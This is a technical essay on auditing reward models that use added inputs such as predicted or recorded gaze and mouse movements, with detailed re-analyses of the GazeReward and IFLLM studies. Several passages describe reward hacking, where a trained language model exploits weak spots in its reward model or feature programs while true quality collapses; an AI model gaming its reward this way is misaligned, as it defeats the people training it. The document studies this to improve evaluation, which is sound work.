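A judge can also pick the right answer for a bad reason. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two LLM judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose scores on three benchmarks differed by at most 0.6 points. They used each judge to train the same language model. The model kept improving with Qwen3-14B, but with RRM-32B its performance collapsed even as its reward rose. When the judges chose correctly on PPE's human preferences, their stated reasons failed to match a reference explanation 62% of the time for RRM-32B and 37% for Qwen3-14B.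 Gemini-3-Pro wrote the references and judged the matches, so these rates, unlike the collapse, partly reflect that model's judgment.

### What PPE and RewardBench 2 predicted

Frick and colleagues checked PPE against human votes. Nine reward models each scored 16 answers by Llama 3.1 8B to each of 8,000 prompts. The top answer became the chosen one and a randomly ranked answer the rejected one. The team trained Llama on each set of pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs without a reinforcement learning loop, and collected 12,190 votes on the results in Chatbot Arena. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* lists the scores:

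| Reward model | Accuracy on PPE's hard human-preference prompts | Arena score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 1189 |
| None (original Llama) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork 8B (2024) | 62.4% | 1176 |
| Skywork 27B (2024) | 56.6% | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | 1173 |
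| Nemotron-4 340B | 59.3% | 1172 |

Training with four of the nine reward models produced language models that scored no higher than the original, although the margins of error are about ±10 points. A baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which presumably just favours longer answers, gets 59.8% on the same prompts, a higher score than three of the nine reward models.

Accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor of the Arena scores, with a reported correlation of 0.77. With only nine models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the team found this measure by comparing many. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena scores. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the Arena scores slightly better than its average accuracy did, probably because training can exploit any weak spot. An added input that raises average accuracy but lowers accuracy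 on code, for example, may therefore make the trained model worse.

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models by having each one pick the best of 16 answers on seven public tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The models' results had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. That is strong, but the models varied widely in quality. If the RewardBench 2 scores had a standard deviation of 10 points and the two sets of scores were jointly normal, a model that led another by 6 points on RewardBench 2 would also do better on the seven tests about 77% of the time.

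The link was much weaker for PPO. The language model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks at the start and 60.3 after training with DPO. PPO reached roughly the same level as DPO with every reward model that suited the training setup and scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on RewardBench 2. Results were much lower when the reward model was built on a different branch of the Llama family from the language model, or was trained on different kinds of prompts from those used in PPO. Some of the highest-scoring reward models failed because they were built on a different branch. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy a good reward model's training recipe instead of using the finished model.

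Because of this plateau, PPO may give equal results with and without the added input even if the input improved the reward model. Best-of-N sampling is the more sensitive test.

### Added inputs when every answer is new

Answers that the language model has just written have no recorded input. Frick and colleagues' experiment needed scores for 128,000 answers. At one minute per answer, reading them all would take one person about a year of full-time work.

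Researchers can use recordings to train the reward model and then score new answers without them. They can also train a second model to predict the recordings from the text and use its predictions as a derived input. In both cases, the relevant accuracy is the one measured without real recordings. If a reward model gets 70% with recorded gaze, 65% with predicted gaze and 64% with text alone, only the 1-point gain of predicted gaze over text alone is available in training.

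A user profile is available if the users are known, but the language model must receive it as well as the reward model. Otherwise, the language model can't adapt its answers to each user and will learn answers that suit the average user. *Personalized RewardBench* includes both best-of-N and PPO tests for reward models that use a profile.

When a program computes an added input from each new answer, the language model can learn to exploit that program as well as the reward model. For example, if the reward model has learned that long predicted reading times go with thorough answers, the language model may start to use rare words that raise the prediction. The program that predicts reading times may never have processed such text before. An auditor can plot the average feature values during training and read a sample of answers whenever an average leaves the range of the original preference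 data.

Updating the reward model along with the language model may help. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies. As a remedy, the paper proposes adding the language model's internal states to the reward model's input, because these states differ when an answer exploits the reward model.

### A fair downstream comparison

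The comparison should include the original language model and versions of it trained with the text-only reward model, the placebo reward model and the reward model that receives the added input. The trained versions should share the same starting point, prompts, number of steps and tuning budget, and each should be trained with at least three random seeds. The auditor should also report the variance of each reward model's scores on the language model's own answers, since an added input can change it.

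An equal-compute comparison includes the compute used to produce the features. If they add 30% to the total compute for generating and scoring an answer, best-of-16 with the features uses about as much compute as best-of-21 without them. The five extra candidates alone raise the expected maximum of normally distributed scores by 7%.

True quality can rise and then fall during training, so a comparison at a single step may favour one reward model only because of the step chosen. The auditor should save the language model trained against each reward model at regular intervals, choose the best checkpoint from each run on validation prompts, and compare the chosen checkpoints on new prompts. Plotting quality against each language model's distance from the original model also helps.

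Judges tend to prefer longer answers, and length-controlled evaluation is now common for this reason, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025). One version fits

$$P(\text{new model wins})=\sigma(a+b\,\Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in log length between the two answers. The win rate at equal length is $\sigma(a)$. A model that wins 58% of comparisons might win only 52% after this correction, in which case most of its lead came with longer answers. Both figures belong in the paper, because the extra length may be useful.

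An LLM judge can handle most of the comparisons, but it should be unrelated to any model that produced the features or the training labels. People should then judge a random sample without knowing which model wrote which answer. About 785 independent votes give an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%, which is roughly the rate the best model in the Arena experiment would have against the original Llama.

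*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that human approval is both the training signal and the test, so the same mistakes can affect both. If annotators reward confident errors, the reward model will learn to reward them too, and new human voters may approve of the result. The comparison therefore also needs tasks with checkable answers, and some judges with enough time and expertise to verify what they read.

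## Example audit: predicted eye movements

GazeReward is a reward model that receives estimates of how long a reader would look at each word. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues posted the first version of their paper in October 2024 and presented it at the ICLR conference in 2025. They report accuracy gains of over 10% and describe the new signal as implicit human feedback. However, two programs predicted the reading times from the text, and nobody was recorded reading these answers. The reading times are therefore a derived input and could help only a less than ideal reward model. The audit has to find out how they helped.

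### From text to reading times

The first predictor is a small neural network with 17.5 million parameters that outputs one number per token, the total reading time. The second builds on the language model RoBERTa and outputs five numbers per token, including the length of the first fixation (a pause of the eye) and the share of readers who fixate on the word at all. Both learned from recordings of people reading ordinary English. The sets of recordings are small, with 189 to 2,449 sentences each, and contain no preference labels. Both predictors stay frozen while the reward model trains, so they can't learn from the labels then either. Leakage through the features is therefore unlikely.

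A small trainable network, the projector, turns each token's numbers into a vector the same length as the reward model's own token embeddings. One version, GazeConcat, places these vectors before the text, between two marker tokens. The other, GazeAdd, adds them to the embeddings of the matching words. The rest is an ordinary reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss.

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues used three base models and two datasets. OASST1 contains conversations written and ranked by volunteers, and the team kept the two most distinct answers to each prompt. In HelpSteer2, annotators rated each answer, and the team treated the one with the higher helpfulness score as the chosen answer. This gave 6,567 training pairs from OASST1 and 5,938 from HelpSteer2. The team also used RewardBench to test the models trained on OASST1.

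### The gains in points and pairs

The paper reports its gains as relative percentages. The table converts the best result for each base model to percentage points and net test pairs. The last column shows the average gain across all gaze versions of each base model. There are six versions for each Llama model and three for Mistral, which the team could not combine with GazeAdd. The RewardBench pair counts assume that all 2,985 pairs have equal weight.

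| Test set | Base model | Text only | Best with gaze | Gain in points | Net pairs | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (364 pairs) | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 54.7% | 62.3% | 7.6 | 28 | 5.7 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 62.4% | 9.1 | 33 | 6.3 |
| | Mistral 7B | 54.1% | 58.7% | 4.6 | 17 | 3.3 |
| OASST1 (416 pairs) | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9% | 70.2% | 4.3 | 18 | 3.7 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 65.5% | 71.5% | 6.0 | 25 | 4.3 |
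| | Mistral 7B | 66.3% | 71.0% | 4.7 | 20 | 3.3 |
| RewardBench | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 46.9% | 58.4% | 11.5 | 343 | 10.0 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 50.9% | 58.5% | 7.6 | 227 | 5.4 |
| | Mistral 7B | 41.2% | 60.5% | 19.3 | 576 | 19.0 |

The 9.1-point gain on HelpSteer2 appears in the paper as 17.0%, and the 19.3-point gain on RewardBench appears as 46.9%. No gain on HelpSteer2 or OASST1 reaches 10 percentage points.

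Luck probably doesn't explain the largest HelpSteer2 gain, which was nine points. A gain on 364 pairs has a standard error of about 2.6 points, and the best of six useless versions would appear to gain only about 2.4 points if they differed on a quarter of the pairs. The OASST1 results are less certain because average gains of 3 to 4 points are less than two standard errors. All 30 gaze versions beat their baselines on these two datasets, but this is weaker evidence than 30 independent wins because the versions share 780 test pairs and only six baselines.

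The results on these two datasets are averages over three seeds, with asterisks marking statistical significance. The paper doesn't name the significance test or report the number of pairs gained and lost, so readers can't run McNemar's test from the published figures. The RewardBench results have no error bars and come from what the paper calls its best performing models.

Two statements in the text also disagree with the tables. According to the text, five features from the second predictor beat two in only one case, but in the tables five did better in six of ten comparisons. The text also states that five features sometimes did worse than none, but in the tables every version beats its baseline. The text may describe an earlier set of results.

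### Baselines near and below chance

After training on almost 6,000 pairs, none of the three HelpSteer2 baselines is clearly better than guessing. The highest, 54.7%, is 1.8 standard errors above 50%. A gain over such a baseline shows that the gaze model learned something the text-only model did not, but it could be something easy to learn.

The RewardBench baselines are stranger. Random guessing on 2,985 pairs gives 50% accuracy, with a standard error of 0.9 points, so Mistral's 41.2% is more than nine standard errors below chance. If the model never gave both answers in a pair the same score, reversing its rankings would raise its accuracy to 58.8%. This holds whether the paper weighted the pairs equally or averaged the benchmark's sections, because each section's accuracy would become 100% minus its original value. The best gaze version scores 60.5%, only 1.7 points more than the reversed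 baseline. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the same comparison reduces the gain from 11.5 points to 5.3.

Reversing the Mistral baseline's scores shows that they separated RewardBench's chosen and rejected answers almost as well as the gaze model's did, but in the wrong direction. The reversed scores aren't a fair baseline, because choosing the direction requires the test labels. Still, a 46.9% gain from correcting the direction is very different from an equally large improvement in the ability to judge answers.

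The below-chance score probably came from a style cue that favored the wrong responses, as with the public reward models that scored between 4% and 11% on RewardBench's mathematics pairs. Changes in two groups of pairs could produce Mistral's whole gain. If accuracy rose from 10% to 90% on the 447 mathematics pairs, and from 30% to 75% on the 490 safety pairs in which the right choice is a refusal or harmless reply, that would add 578 correct pairs with no change elsewhere. The paper doesn't give scores for the 23 subsets, so a reader can't tell whether this happened.

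Lopez-Cardona and colleagues attribute the low baselines to small training sets and to base models with fewer than nine billion parameters. Model size is not a convincing reason, because Lambert and colleagues list reward models built on Mistral 7B at 76.9 and 79.3, and several built on Llama 3 8B above 80. Those developers generally had far more preference data, so a small training set could explain a baseline near 50%, but not one of 41% unless some cue also led the model toward the wrong answers. The gaze models score 52.5 to 60.5%, which is also far below these text-only models.

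Published scores for HelpSteer2 and OASST1 are harder to compare because they depend on how researchers select the pairs. Choosing the two most distinct answers should make OASST1 easier than choosing two at random. The HelpSteer2 experiment uses about 7,350 of the dataset's roughly 10,000 pairs, presumably because the others had equal helpfulness scores. The best comparison would use a public text-only reward model that was not trained on either dataset and run it on the same 364 and 416 test pairs, which requires no further training. If that model scored 70% on HelpSteer2, the 53% baseline would reflect a weak training procedure rather than a lack of information in the text.

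### Tuning and trainable parameters

The team says it tuned both the text-only baseline and GazeConcat, trying several batch sizes, learning rates and schedules, and picked checkpoints by validation loss. It reused the resulting settings for GazeAdd. This counts in the paper's favour, because GazeAdd produced the largest gains on HelpSteer2 without its own hyperparameter search.

However, the search covered only learning rates of 0.000001, 0.000005, 0.00001 and 0.00005, and the team chose the highest, so an even higher rate might have worked better. (One sentence gives the best value as 0.0005, which seems to be a misprint.) The baseline may therefore be undertrained, which would fit its near-chance results on HelpSteer2. The gaze models used the same rate, but the extra input may have changed how quickly they learned.

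Lopez-Cardona and colleagues acknowledge that the gaze models have slightly more parameters. The projector has 0.53 million, which is negligible beside the roughly 525 million in Llama 3's embedding layer. The embedding layer matters more if only the gaze models trained it. The team says it trained this layer because of the new tokens for the chat format and for GazeConcat's markers. Llama 3 8B Instruct already has the chat tokens, so its text-only baseline needed no new ones. If the code left the embedding layer frozen in that baseline, the two models differed by hundreds of millions of trainable parameters. This is unclear from the paper, but readers should be able to check the public code.

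Extra sequence length can't fully explain the gains, because GazeAdd leaves the input length unchanged and gains about as much as GazeConcat, which roughly doubles it. The paper points out that the shared base checkpoints also make contamination a less likely cause.

### How much of the reading time reaches the model

The paper includes the projector's code, which raises a doubt about the version with the largest HelpSteer2 gain. That version adds a single number per token, the total reading time $x$. The projector's first layer computes $wx+b$ for 128 pairs of weights and biases. The next step, layer normalisation, subtracts the average of these 128 values and divides by their standard deviation. Multiplying all of them by the same number doesn't change the result, so

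$$\text{Norm}(wx+b)=\text{Norm}(w+b/x)\approx\text{Norm}(w)\quad\text{when } x \text{ is large}$$

In the paper's worked example, the first predictor's reading times are about 7 to 11. With the usual random starting weights, reading times of 5 and 15 would produce vectors with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. A reading time of zero, which the code assigns to chat-format tokens, produces an almost unrelated vector. The reward model would therefore receive a clear signal of whether a token is a word or a format token, but only a faint signal of how long people look at the word.

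Training could correct this, but it was probably too short. Two passes over 5,938 pairs in batches of eight make about 1,485 updates. At a learning rate of 0.00005, each weight typically moves by less than 0.08 in total, while the starting weights in the first layer range from −1 to 1.

The added vectors are also large. Their entries typically start at a size of about 0.4, whereas those of a language model's token embeddings are usually a few hundredths or less. During training, dropout sets a random 30% of the added entries to zero on each forward pass. GazeAdd may therefore work mostly as a large, noisy offset to the text embeddings, which could regularise the model or change training in some other way.

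This result is calculated from the published code, not measured. It would be wrong if another part of the program rescales the reading times first, and it applies less to the versions with two or five features, because normalisation keeps the ratios between features. Someone with the code could check it in an hour by printing the projector's outputs for a few words.

### Length and the OASST-ETC recordings

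GazeReward has no length control, although its features clearly encode answer length. GazeConcat prepends one vector to the text for each token the predictor reads, so a longer answer gets more vectors.

A later dataset suggests that this matters. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of 24 people as they read and compared pairs of OASST1 answers. The chosen answers were much longer, with an effect size of 3.37. That figure is based on each reader's average over 30 pairs. Averaging shrinks the random spread by a factor of $\sqrt{30}$, so the effect for a single pair is about $3.37/\sqrt{30}=0.62$ standard deviations. If the length differences follow a normal distribution, the chosen answer is longer in about 73% of pairs.

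This is a rough estimate, and the team selected pairs that fit on a screen. But 73% is higher than every OASST1 result in the GazeReward paper, including the best gaze version's 71.5%. If GazeReward's 416 test pairs are similar, a program that counts words would beat the baselines by about 7 points and match or beat the gaze models. The reported gain could then come from the gaze models making better use of length.

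In the gaze recordings, people spent more time per word on the rejected answers on average. The effect was small, at 0.20 standard deviations, so picking the answer with the shorter average reading time per word would be right about 58% of the time. With reading times predicted by GazeReward's second predictor, the effect was 0.12, or about 55%. On the 107 pairs where all three readers agreed, the difference was still significant in the recordings but not in the predictions, although a difference as small as 0.12 would be hard to detect in so few pairs.

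Averages discard most of the detail in a sequence of reading times, so these figures are not an upper limit on what the features could contribute. But they make it less plausible that predicted gaze contains a strong signal of preference that the text-only model had missed. The team expected the predictor to do worse than real recordings because its training data didn't include people judging chatbot answers, and suggests using the new data to improve it.

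### Gaze-based reward models in RLHF

Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025) came closest to a replication in *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*. They trained a GazeReward model on Mistral 7B, using the version that places five features before the text, but didn't publish its pairwise accuracy. They used gaze-based reward models to train language models with PPO and scored the results with an unrelated reward model. The table shows averages over three seeds.

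| Language model and data | Reward | Final score | Steps to converge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA type, Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | Ordinary | 1.09 ± 0.08 | 41.4 |
| | Gaze-based reward model | 1.19 ± 0.10 | 28.3 |
| | Ordinary score spread by gaze | 1.22 ± 0.12 | 22.3 |
| Mistral, OASST2 | Ordinary | 1.21 ± 0.15 | 53.4 |
| | Gaze-based reward model | 1.10 ± 0.31 | 29.2 |
| | Ordinary score spread by gaze | 1.16 ± 0.25 | 30.6 |

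Training converged in roughly half to two thirds of the usual number of steps, but the final scores were about the same. If the gaze model were much better at judging answers, the final language model should also be better, although the judge used here may be too weak to detect the difference, since it agrees with only 69% of the human choices in the Anthropic data.

Razin and colleagues' work on reward variance showed that training can speed up without a more accurate reward model. Adding gaze may simply have widened the spread of the reward model's scores, but Galliamov and colleagues don't report that spread.

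The method in the rows marked "spread by gaze" divides an ordinary reward model's score among the answer's words, giving more to words with longer predicted reading times. This sped up training about as much as the gaze-based reward model did. Galliamov and colleagues suggest that it works by directing the reward to informative words, such as nouns and verbs. But they also cite earlier work that sped up training by spreading the reward according to a model's own attention. They did not test dividing the score equally or by shuffled reading times, which would show whether gaze adds anything beyond spreading the reward.

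*AlEYEgnment* (Bondar, Reich and Jäger) also uses gaze in preference training, but without a reward model. It adds a term to the DPO loss that compares a language model's internal representation of a sentence with one derived from readers' eye movements. Because the method is different, its results can't confirm or refute GazeReward's accuracy gains.

### The cheapest way to separate the explanations

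The HelpSteer2 gain would probably appear again on another 364 pairs from the same source, but the evidence that it comes from reading behaviour is weak. An undertrained baseline, the regularising effect of a noisy offset, and easier access to length could each account for much of it. The eye-movement predictors may also have contributed something useful about language that the reward model couldn't learn from 6,000 pairs. Testing with three base models and two predictors makes a chance result less likely, but each of these explanations could apply to all of them.

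Without training any models, an auditor can run the program that always picks the longer answer on all three test sets, which takes minutes, and score a public reward model on the same pairs. With trained copies of the models, the auditor could break down RewardBench accuracy by subset to see which subsets contain Mistral's 576 extra pairs.

The most informative training run is a placebo with constant reading times. It would use GazeAdd with Llama 3 8B on HelpSteer2, the setting with the 9.1-point gain, and give every word the average reading time from the training set. Chat-format tokens would keep their zeros, and nothing else would change. The team's training runs took 20 to 50 hours on one GPU, so three seeds would need 60 to 150 GPU-hours. The placebo should take only a few lines of changes to the public code.

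If the constant version scores about 62%, the predicted eye movements contributed nothing measurable, and the next step would be to find out why the baseline was so weak, starting by retraining it with learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.0002. If the constant version stays near 53%, the differences between reading times matter. A second placebo, using reading times from a different answer of the same length, would then show whether the times have to belong to the right words.

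A result in between, such as 58%, would be hard to interpret with only 364 test pairs. The auditor can also test all of the versions on the 8,143 OASST1 pairs, because models trained on HelpSteer2 were not trained on them. If two versions differ on a quarter of those pairs, the test can reliably detect a gap of about 1.6 points.

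## Example audit: recorded gaze and mouse movements

GazeReward's reading times came from programs. IFLLM, a dataset that Chang and colleagues published in June 2026, contains recorded gaze and mouse movements from the people who chose between the answers, so it can carry information that the text lacks. Chang and colleagues report that adding these inputs raises a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64%. They also report that the inputs nearly triple the improvement in language models trained on the preferences of a different reward model. Neither comparison changes only the input.

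### The web task

Fifty-nine workers from the crowdsourcing service Mechanical Turk asked 1,336 questions about set topics on a purpose-built website. In the 695 pairwise samples, the worker saw two answers side by side and chose one. About ten times a second, the site logged the mouse position, the estimated gaze position and the character of text being viewed. WebGazer, an open-source program, estimated gaze from the worker's own webcam.

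Chang and colleagues turned these logs into more than 120 features, including the time spent on each answer, the furthest character reached, and the average reading position in each of 20 time windows. The average reading positions alone make up 80 features (20 windows for each of two answers, for both gaze and mouse). A random forest, which averages the votes of many small decision trees, then predicts the choice from these features.

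The site encouraged workers to move the mouse to wherever they were looking. Chang and colleagues present the results as showing the value of implicit feedback "in the wild", but ordinary chatbot users get no such instruction and may leave the mouse still while they read. So the mouse signal is probably stronger in this dataset than in normal use.

### Splitting the gain

| Model | Input | Accuracy | Correct pairs |
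|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Text | 55.5% | 386 |
| ModernBERT | Text and selected features | 59.0% | 410 |
| Random forest | All features | 60.7% | 422 |
| Random forest | Selected features without mouse | 60.9% | 423 |
| Random forest | Selected features without gaze | 62.7% | 436 |
| Random forest | Selected features | 64.2% | 446 |

The headline gain comes from comparing the first row with the last, which changes the model type, the input and the feature selection together. ModernBERT is a small language model that reads the answers, while the forest uses a list of numbers. When both arms use ModernBERT, the gain is 3.5 points, or 24 pairs. Without feature selection, the forest leads ModernBERT by 5.2 points. Selecting 50 features adds the remaining 3.4 points of the headline gain.

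The 3.5-point figure may be too low. Chang and colleagues gave ModernBERT the features by appending each name and value to the text, and the model had only about 556 training pairs to learn what those numbers meant. Its results also varied a lot between folds. A forest suits this kind of data better, but the main table doesn't include a forest trained only on text features, such as the lengths of the two answers, so readers can't tell how much of the forest's lead comes from behaviour.

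The text baseline is weak, though other text models did no better. A larger ModernBERT scored 55.8% and Qwen3 1.7B scored 55.5%. Used as prompted judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 53.0% and Gemma 4 31B scored 55.0%. These preferences may be hard to predict from text, but the accuracy of prompted judges is not an upper bound. On PRISM, an ordinary trained reward model beat a prompted one by 11 points. The comparison does not include a public reward model trained on millions of pairs, which could score all 695 pairs in minutes.

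Even 55% may be close to what a program could get without reading anything. The table gives separate F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) for the two choices. If the models pick each side about as often as the workers did, these scores imply that about 54% of the labels fall on one side. A program that always picked that side would then match the accuracy of most of the text models.

Chance probably doesn't explain the whole 8.7-point gain. If the two models' errors are unrelated, they disagree on about 337 pairs and the standard error is 2.6 points. If all 59 workers contributed equally, each supplied about 12 pairs, and a correlation of 0.1 within workers would raise the standard error to 3.8 points. The published error bars measure variation between folds. All three error bars for the best forest match those for the forest without gaze to the last digit, which suggests a copying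 mistake.

### The 50 selected features

Chang and colleagues used all the data to choose the 50 features before cross-validation, so the test labels influenced the choice of inputs. The appendix describes one forest for ranking the features and another for making predictions. It doesn't mention repeating the ranking inside each fold or grouping the folds by worker or topic. The code is public, so a reader can check both.

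A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose 125 independent features were pure noise, and someone kept the 50 that correlated best with all 695 labels. A simple linear classifier using those 50 would score about 58% in five-fold cross-validation instead of 50%. The same leak would add less to a model that already has a real signal, raising accuracy from 60.7% to about 63.3%, most of the way to the reported 64.2%. The true inflation is probably smaller because the actual features overlap heavily. Dropping noisy features can also bring a real improvement.

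The effect of leakage also varies in studies of brain recordings. Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, predicted people's traits from brain scans. Selecting features on all the data raised the correlation between predicted and actual attention problems from 0.01 to 0.48, but for age, which the scans predict well, it rose by only 0.03. IFLLM's signal is weak, so its results are vulnerable to this kind of inflation.

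How much leaky selection inflates results also depends on the type of model and how few features are kept. In *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, Racz and Csukly (2026) found that leaky selection added 7 to 10 points when they kept ten features out of several hundred, but made almost no difference to an ensemble of decision trees that kept half of its features. IFLLM's forest keeps about 40%, so it is closer to the second case.

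Racz and Csukly found a much larger effect, 13 to 33 points for the tree ensemble, when recordings from one person appeared in both training and test folds. That figure doesn't carry over to IFLLM. A patient has the same diagnosis in every recording, so recognising the patient reveals the label. An IFLLM worker chooses the left answer in some pairs and the right in others, so recognising the worker helps only if that worker has a habit, such as favouring one side. One feature, the share of time the worker's head was in the recommended position, could help the forest recognise people.

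### Recordings made during the choice

Many features have a "reviewing" version, which leaves out the periods when the worker was marking a preference or typing a new question, and a "total" version, which includes them. The total version can therefore include time when the worker had already decided and was looking back at the winner, or moving the mouse past it to the form. Even the reviewing version depends on an estimate of when the excluded periods began.

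In the image study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, the model predicted choices with 75.1% accuracy from all gaze features, and the location of the last fixation alone gave 76%. Without that feature, accuracy was 68%, the figure given in the abstract. The side of the first fixation did not predict the choice.

Removing the last fixation doesn't remove all the gaze data recorded while people are choosing. Gaze shifts toward the chosen image during the final second, and by the end of it people were looking at that image about 80% of the time. If the shift was steady, it would give the chosen image up to 0.3 seconds more viewing in that second, depending on how much of it people spent looking at the prompt. The chosen image got only 0.17 seconds more over the whole trial, so much or all of that difference could come from the final second.

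The image study is still the stronger evidence that gaze predicts choices for people outside the training data. It had more trials, a laboratory eye tracker, choices split evenly between left and right, and folds grouped by participant. The 95% interval for its 68% result runs from 61% to 74%. But Papadopoulos and colleagues had no model that judged the images without gaze data, so their result can't show how much gaze would add to a reward model. They consider it premature to learn preferences from gaze without asking people, since 68% is modest and the signal appears only just before the person answers.

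### Mouse movement, scrolling and length

Mouse features do better than gaze features in IFLLM, which Chang and colleagues attribute to scrolling. A worker has to scroll to read a long answer, so the mouse stays over the text and its path follows the reading. This makes the mouse features informative, but it also makes them depend on answer length.

One feature compares the furthest character a worker reached in each answer. If the worker reads both answers to the end, it only records which answer is longer. Chang and colleagues found that workers tended to prefer the answer they got further into, and suggest that people finish what they like. Workers who read everything and preferred long answers would produce a similar pattern.

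They point out that length had little weight in the forest. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because correlated features share importance in a random forest. If five mouse features already encode length, the trees rarely split on word count. A better test is to compare forests with and without the behavioural features, giving both the lengths, then repeat the comparison on pairs whose responses are nearly equal in length.

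### What the webcam measured

The gaze recordings are much less precise than those in the image study, whose tracker had an average error of 0.76 degrees. *WebGazer* (Papoutsaki, Daskalova and colleagues, 2016) reported an average error of 4.17 degrees in a small laboratory test. At 60 centimetres from the screen, that is more than 4 centimetres, or several lines of text. *Systematic Performance Evaluation of WebGazer Webcam-Based Eye Tracking* (Psarra, Krassanakis and Kesidis, 2026) tested the 2016 version with 20 people and found average errors of 10 to 14 degrees across different numbers of calibration points.

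Such data can still show which side of the screen someone is looking at. *Online eye tracking and real-time sentence processing* describes earlier work in which WebGazer reproduced the known link between gaze and choice, although other researchers had advised against using it for reading studies. IFLLM's site also required workers to pass a calibration check. But features such as the reading position in each time window need far more precision than a left–right comparison does.

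WebGazer's estimates may also depend on the mouse. According to Brown University's *WebGazer.js* page, the program calibrates itself from clicks and cursor movements. In the 2016 design, each click served as an example of where the eyes were pointing, and the position of a moving cursor also served as one for up to a fifth of a second. The row "without mouse" may therefore contain some mouse information. A new study could separate the two signals by dropping the instruction about the mouse and recording gaze with continuous calibration turned off, which is possible in jsPsych, a toolkit for browser experiments.

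### Results after training language models

Chang and colleagues used the reward models to label the 695 logged pairs, so they didn't need recordings of new answers. They fine-tuned eight small language models on the dataset's answers, then trained them on these labels with a version of DPO. GPT-4.1 mini compared answers to 300 questions from before and after the DPO training, rating each answer from 1 to 10.

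| Source of the preferences | Agreement with workers | Average rise in score |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' own choices | 100% | 0.11 |
| ModernBERT, text | 55.5% | 0.12 |
| ModernBERT, text and selected features | 59.0% | 0.20 |
| Forest without mouse | 60.9% | 0.11 |
| Forest without gaze | 62.7% | 0.35 |
| Forest with all selected features | 64.2% | 0.19 |

The "nearly triples" claim compares a rise of 0.35 with the text model's rise of 0.12. The most accurate reward model, which produced the 64% headline figure, gained only 0.19. Each rise has a standard error of about 0.05, so the 0.07 difference between that model and the text model is within the noise.

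The first row is stranger, because the workers' own choices agree with the labels perfectly yet helped about as little as the text model's predictions. Chang and colleagues suggest that confidence explains this. The reward models supply a probability for each pair, and their training method gives more weight to confident predictions. The workers' choices had no such weights and went through a slightly different method. Papadopoulos and colleagues offer some indirect support, since people in their data who were less sure switched between the images more often. If confidence is the cause, the recordings are useful for finding clear preferences, and pairwise accuracy is the wrong measure of their value.

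But the table has no placebo run. Three very different sources of preferences gave rises of 0.11 or 0.12. This training may produce such a rise with any labels, because it also includes further fine-tuning on the chosen answers. Training on random labels would test that, and shuffling the forest's confidence values among the pairs would test the other explanation.

Some evidence supports the result for the forest without gaze. It beat the text version for six of the eight language models, and a judge's preference for long answers can't explain the lead, because its language models wrote shorter answers (202 on average, against 227 for the text version, in the paper's unit of length). But if each language model counts as one observation, the average lead is 0.23 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.50. The table's smaller error bars come from 2,400 comparisons, which reuse the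 same 300 questions.

### The human check

Chang and colleagues also paid workers to rate answers to 30 questions from one of the trained models, Llama 3.2 3B. The workers first had to look up a factual claim in each answer, which makes their ratings more careful than a quick vote. For the forest with all selected features, the trained model got the higher overall rating in 22 of 60 judgements and the lower in 9. For the text version, it got the higher rating in 15 of 59 judgements and the lower in 19.

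This is weak evidence in favour of the forest. The two judgements on each question are not independent, and when workers compared the two answers directly, the forest's lead of 30 to 22 was not significant. The check also left out the forest without gaze, which had the best automatic scores.

Chang and colleagues write that GPT-4.1 mini agreed with the workers that the forest did better. Its overall scores for these questions don't support that, since they rose by 0.47 for both versions. On all 300 questions, its scores for Llama rose more with the text version (0.54) than with the forest (0.38). The appendix also gives two figures for the workers' overall rating of the text version, −0.41 in one table and −0.05 in another.

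### Reruns on the existing data

The evidence that workers' behaviour helps predict their choices is fairly strong. The forest with all features used no selection and got 60.7%, about 3.6 standard errors above the 54% from always picking the same side. The image study found the same kind of link with better equipment. The size of the gain over text is much less certain. A reasonable guess is 3 to 5 points for these workers, and some of that may come from length or the act of voting.

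An auditor could resolve most of the uncertainty in an afternoon, because a random forest trains on 695 pairs in seconds. They would first train a forest on the answer lengths and a public reward model's scores, then train another with the behavioural features added. Both forests need the same folds, grouped by worker, with all selection and tuning done inside them. If the first forest gets 58% and the second 62%, the behavioural features add 4 points, and the 64% was partly due to the selection. If both get 60%, the behavioural features add nothing measurable to the lengths and scores.

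The next run would drop every "total" feature and end each recording a few seconds before the worker first touched the preference form. As a placebo, the auditor could swap the behavioural features between pairs with similar lengths. If the gain remains after the first change but disappears after the swap, it comes from how people read the particular answers.

The language model results take more work to check. The two most useful additions are random labels and the workers' own choices weighted by the forest's confidence, each with at least three seeds. A company that wants to label ordinary chat logs would also need new recordings from people who weren't told to move the mouse.
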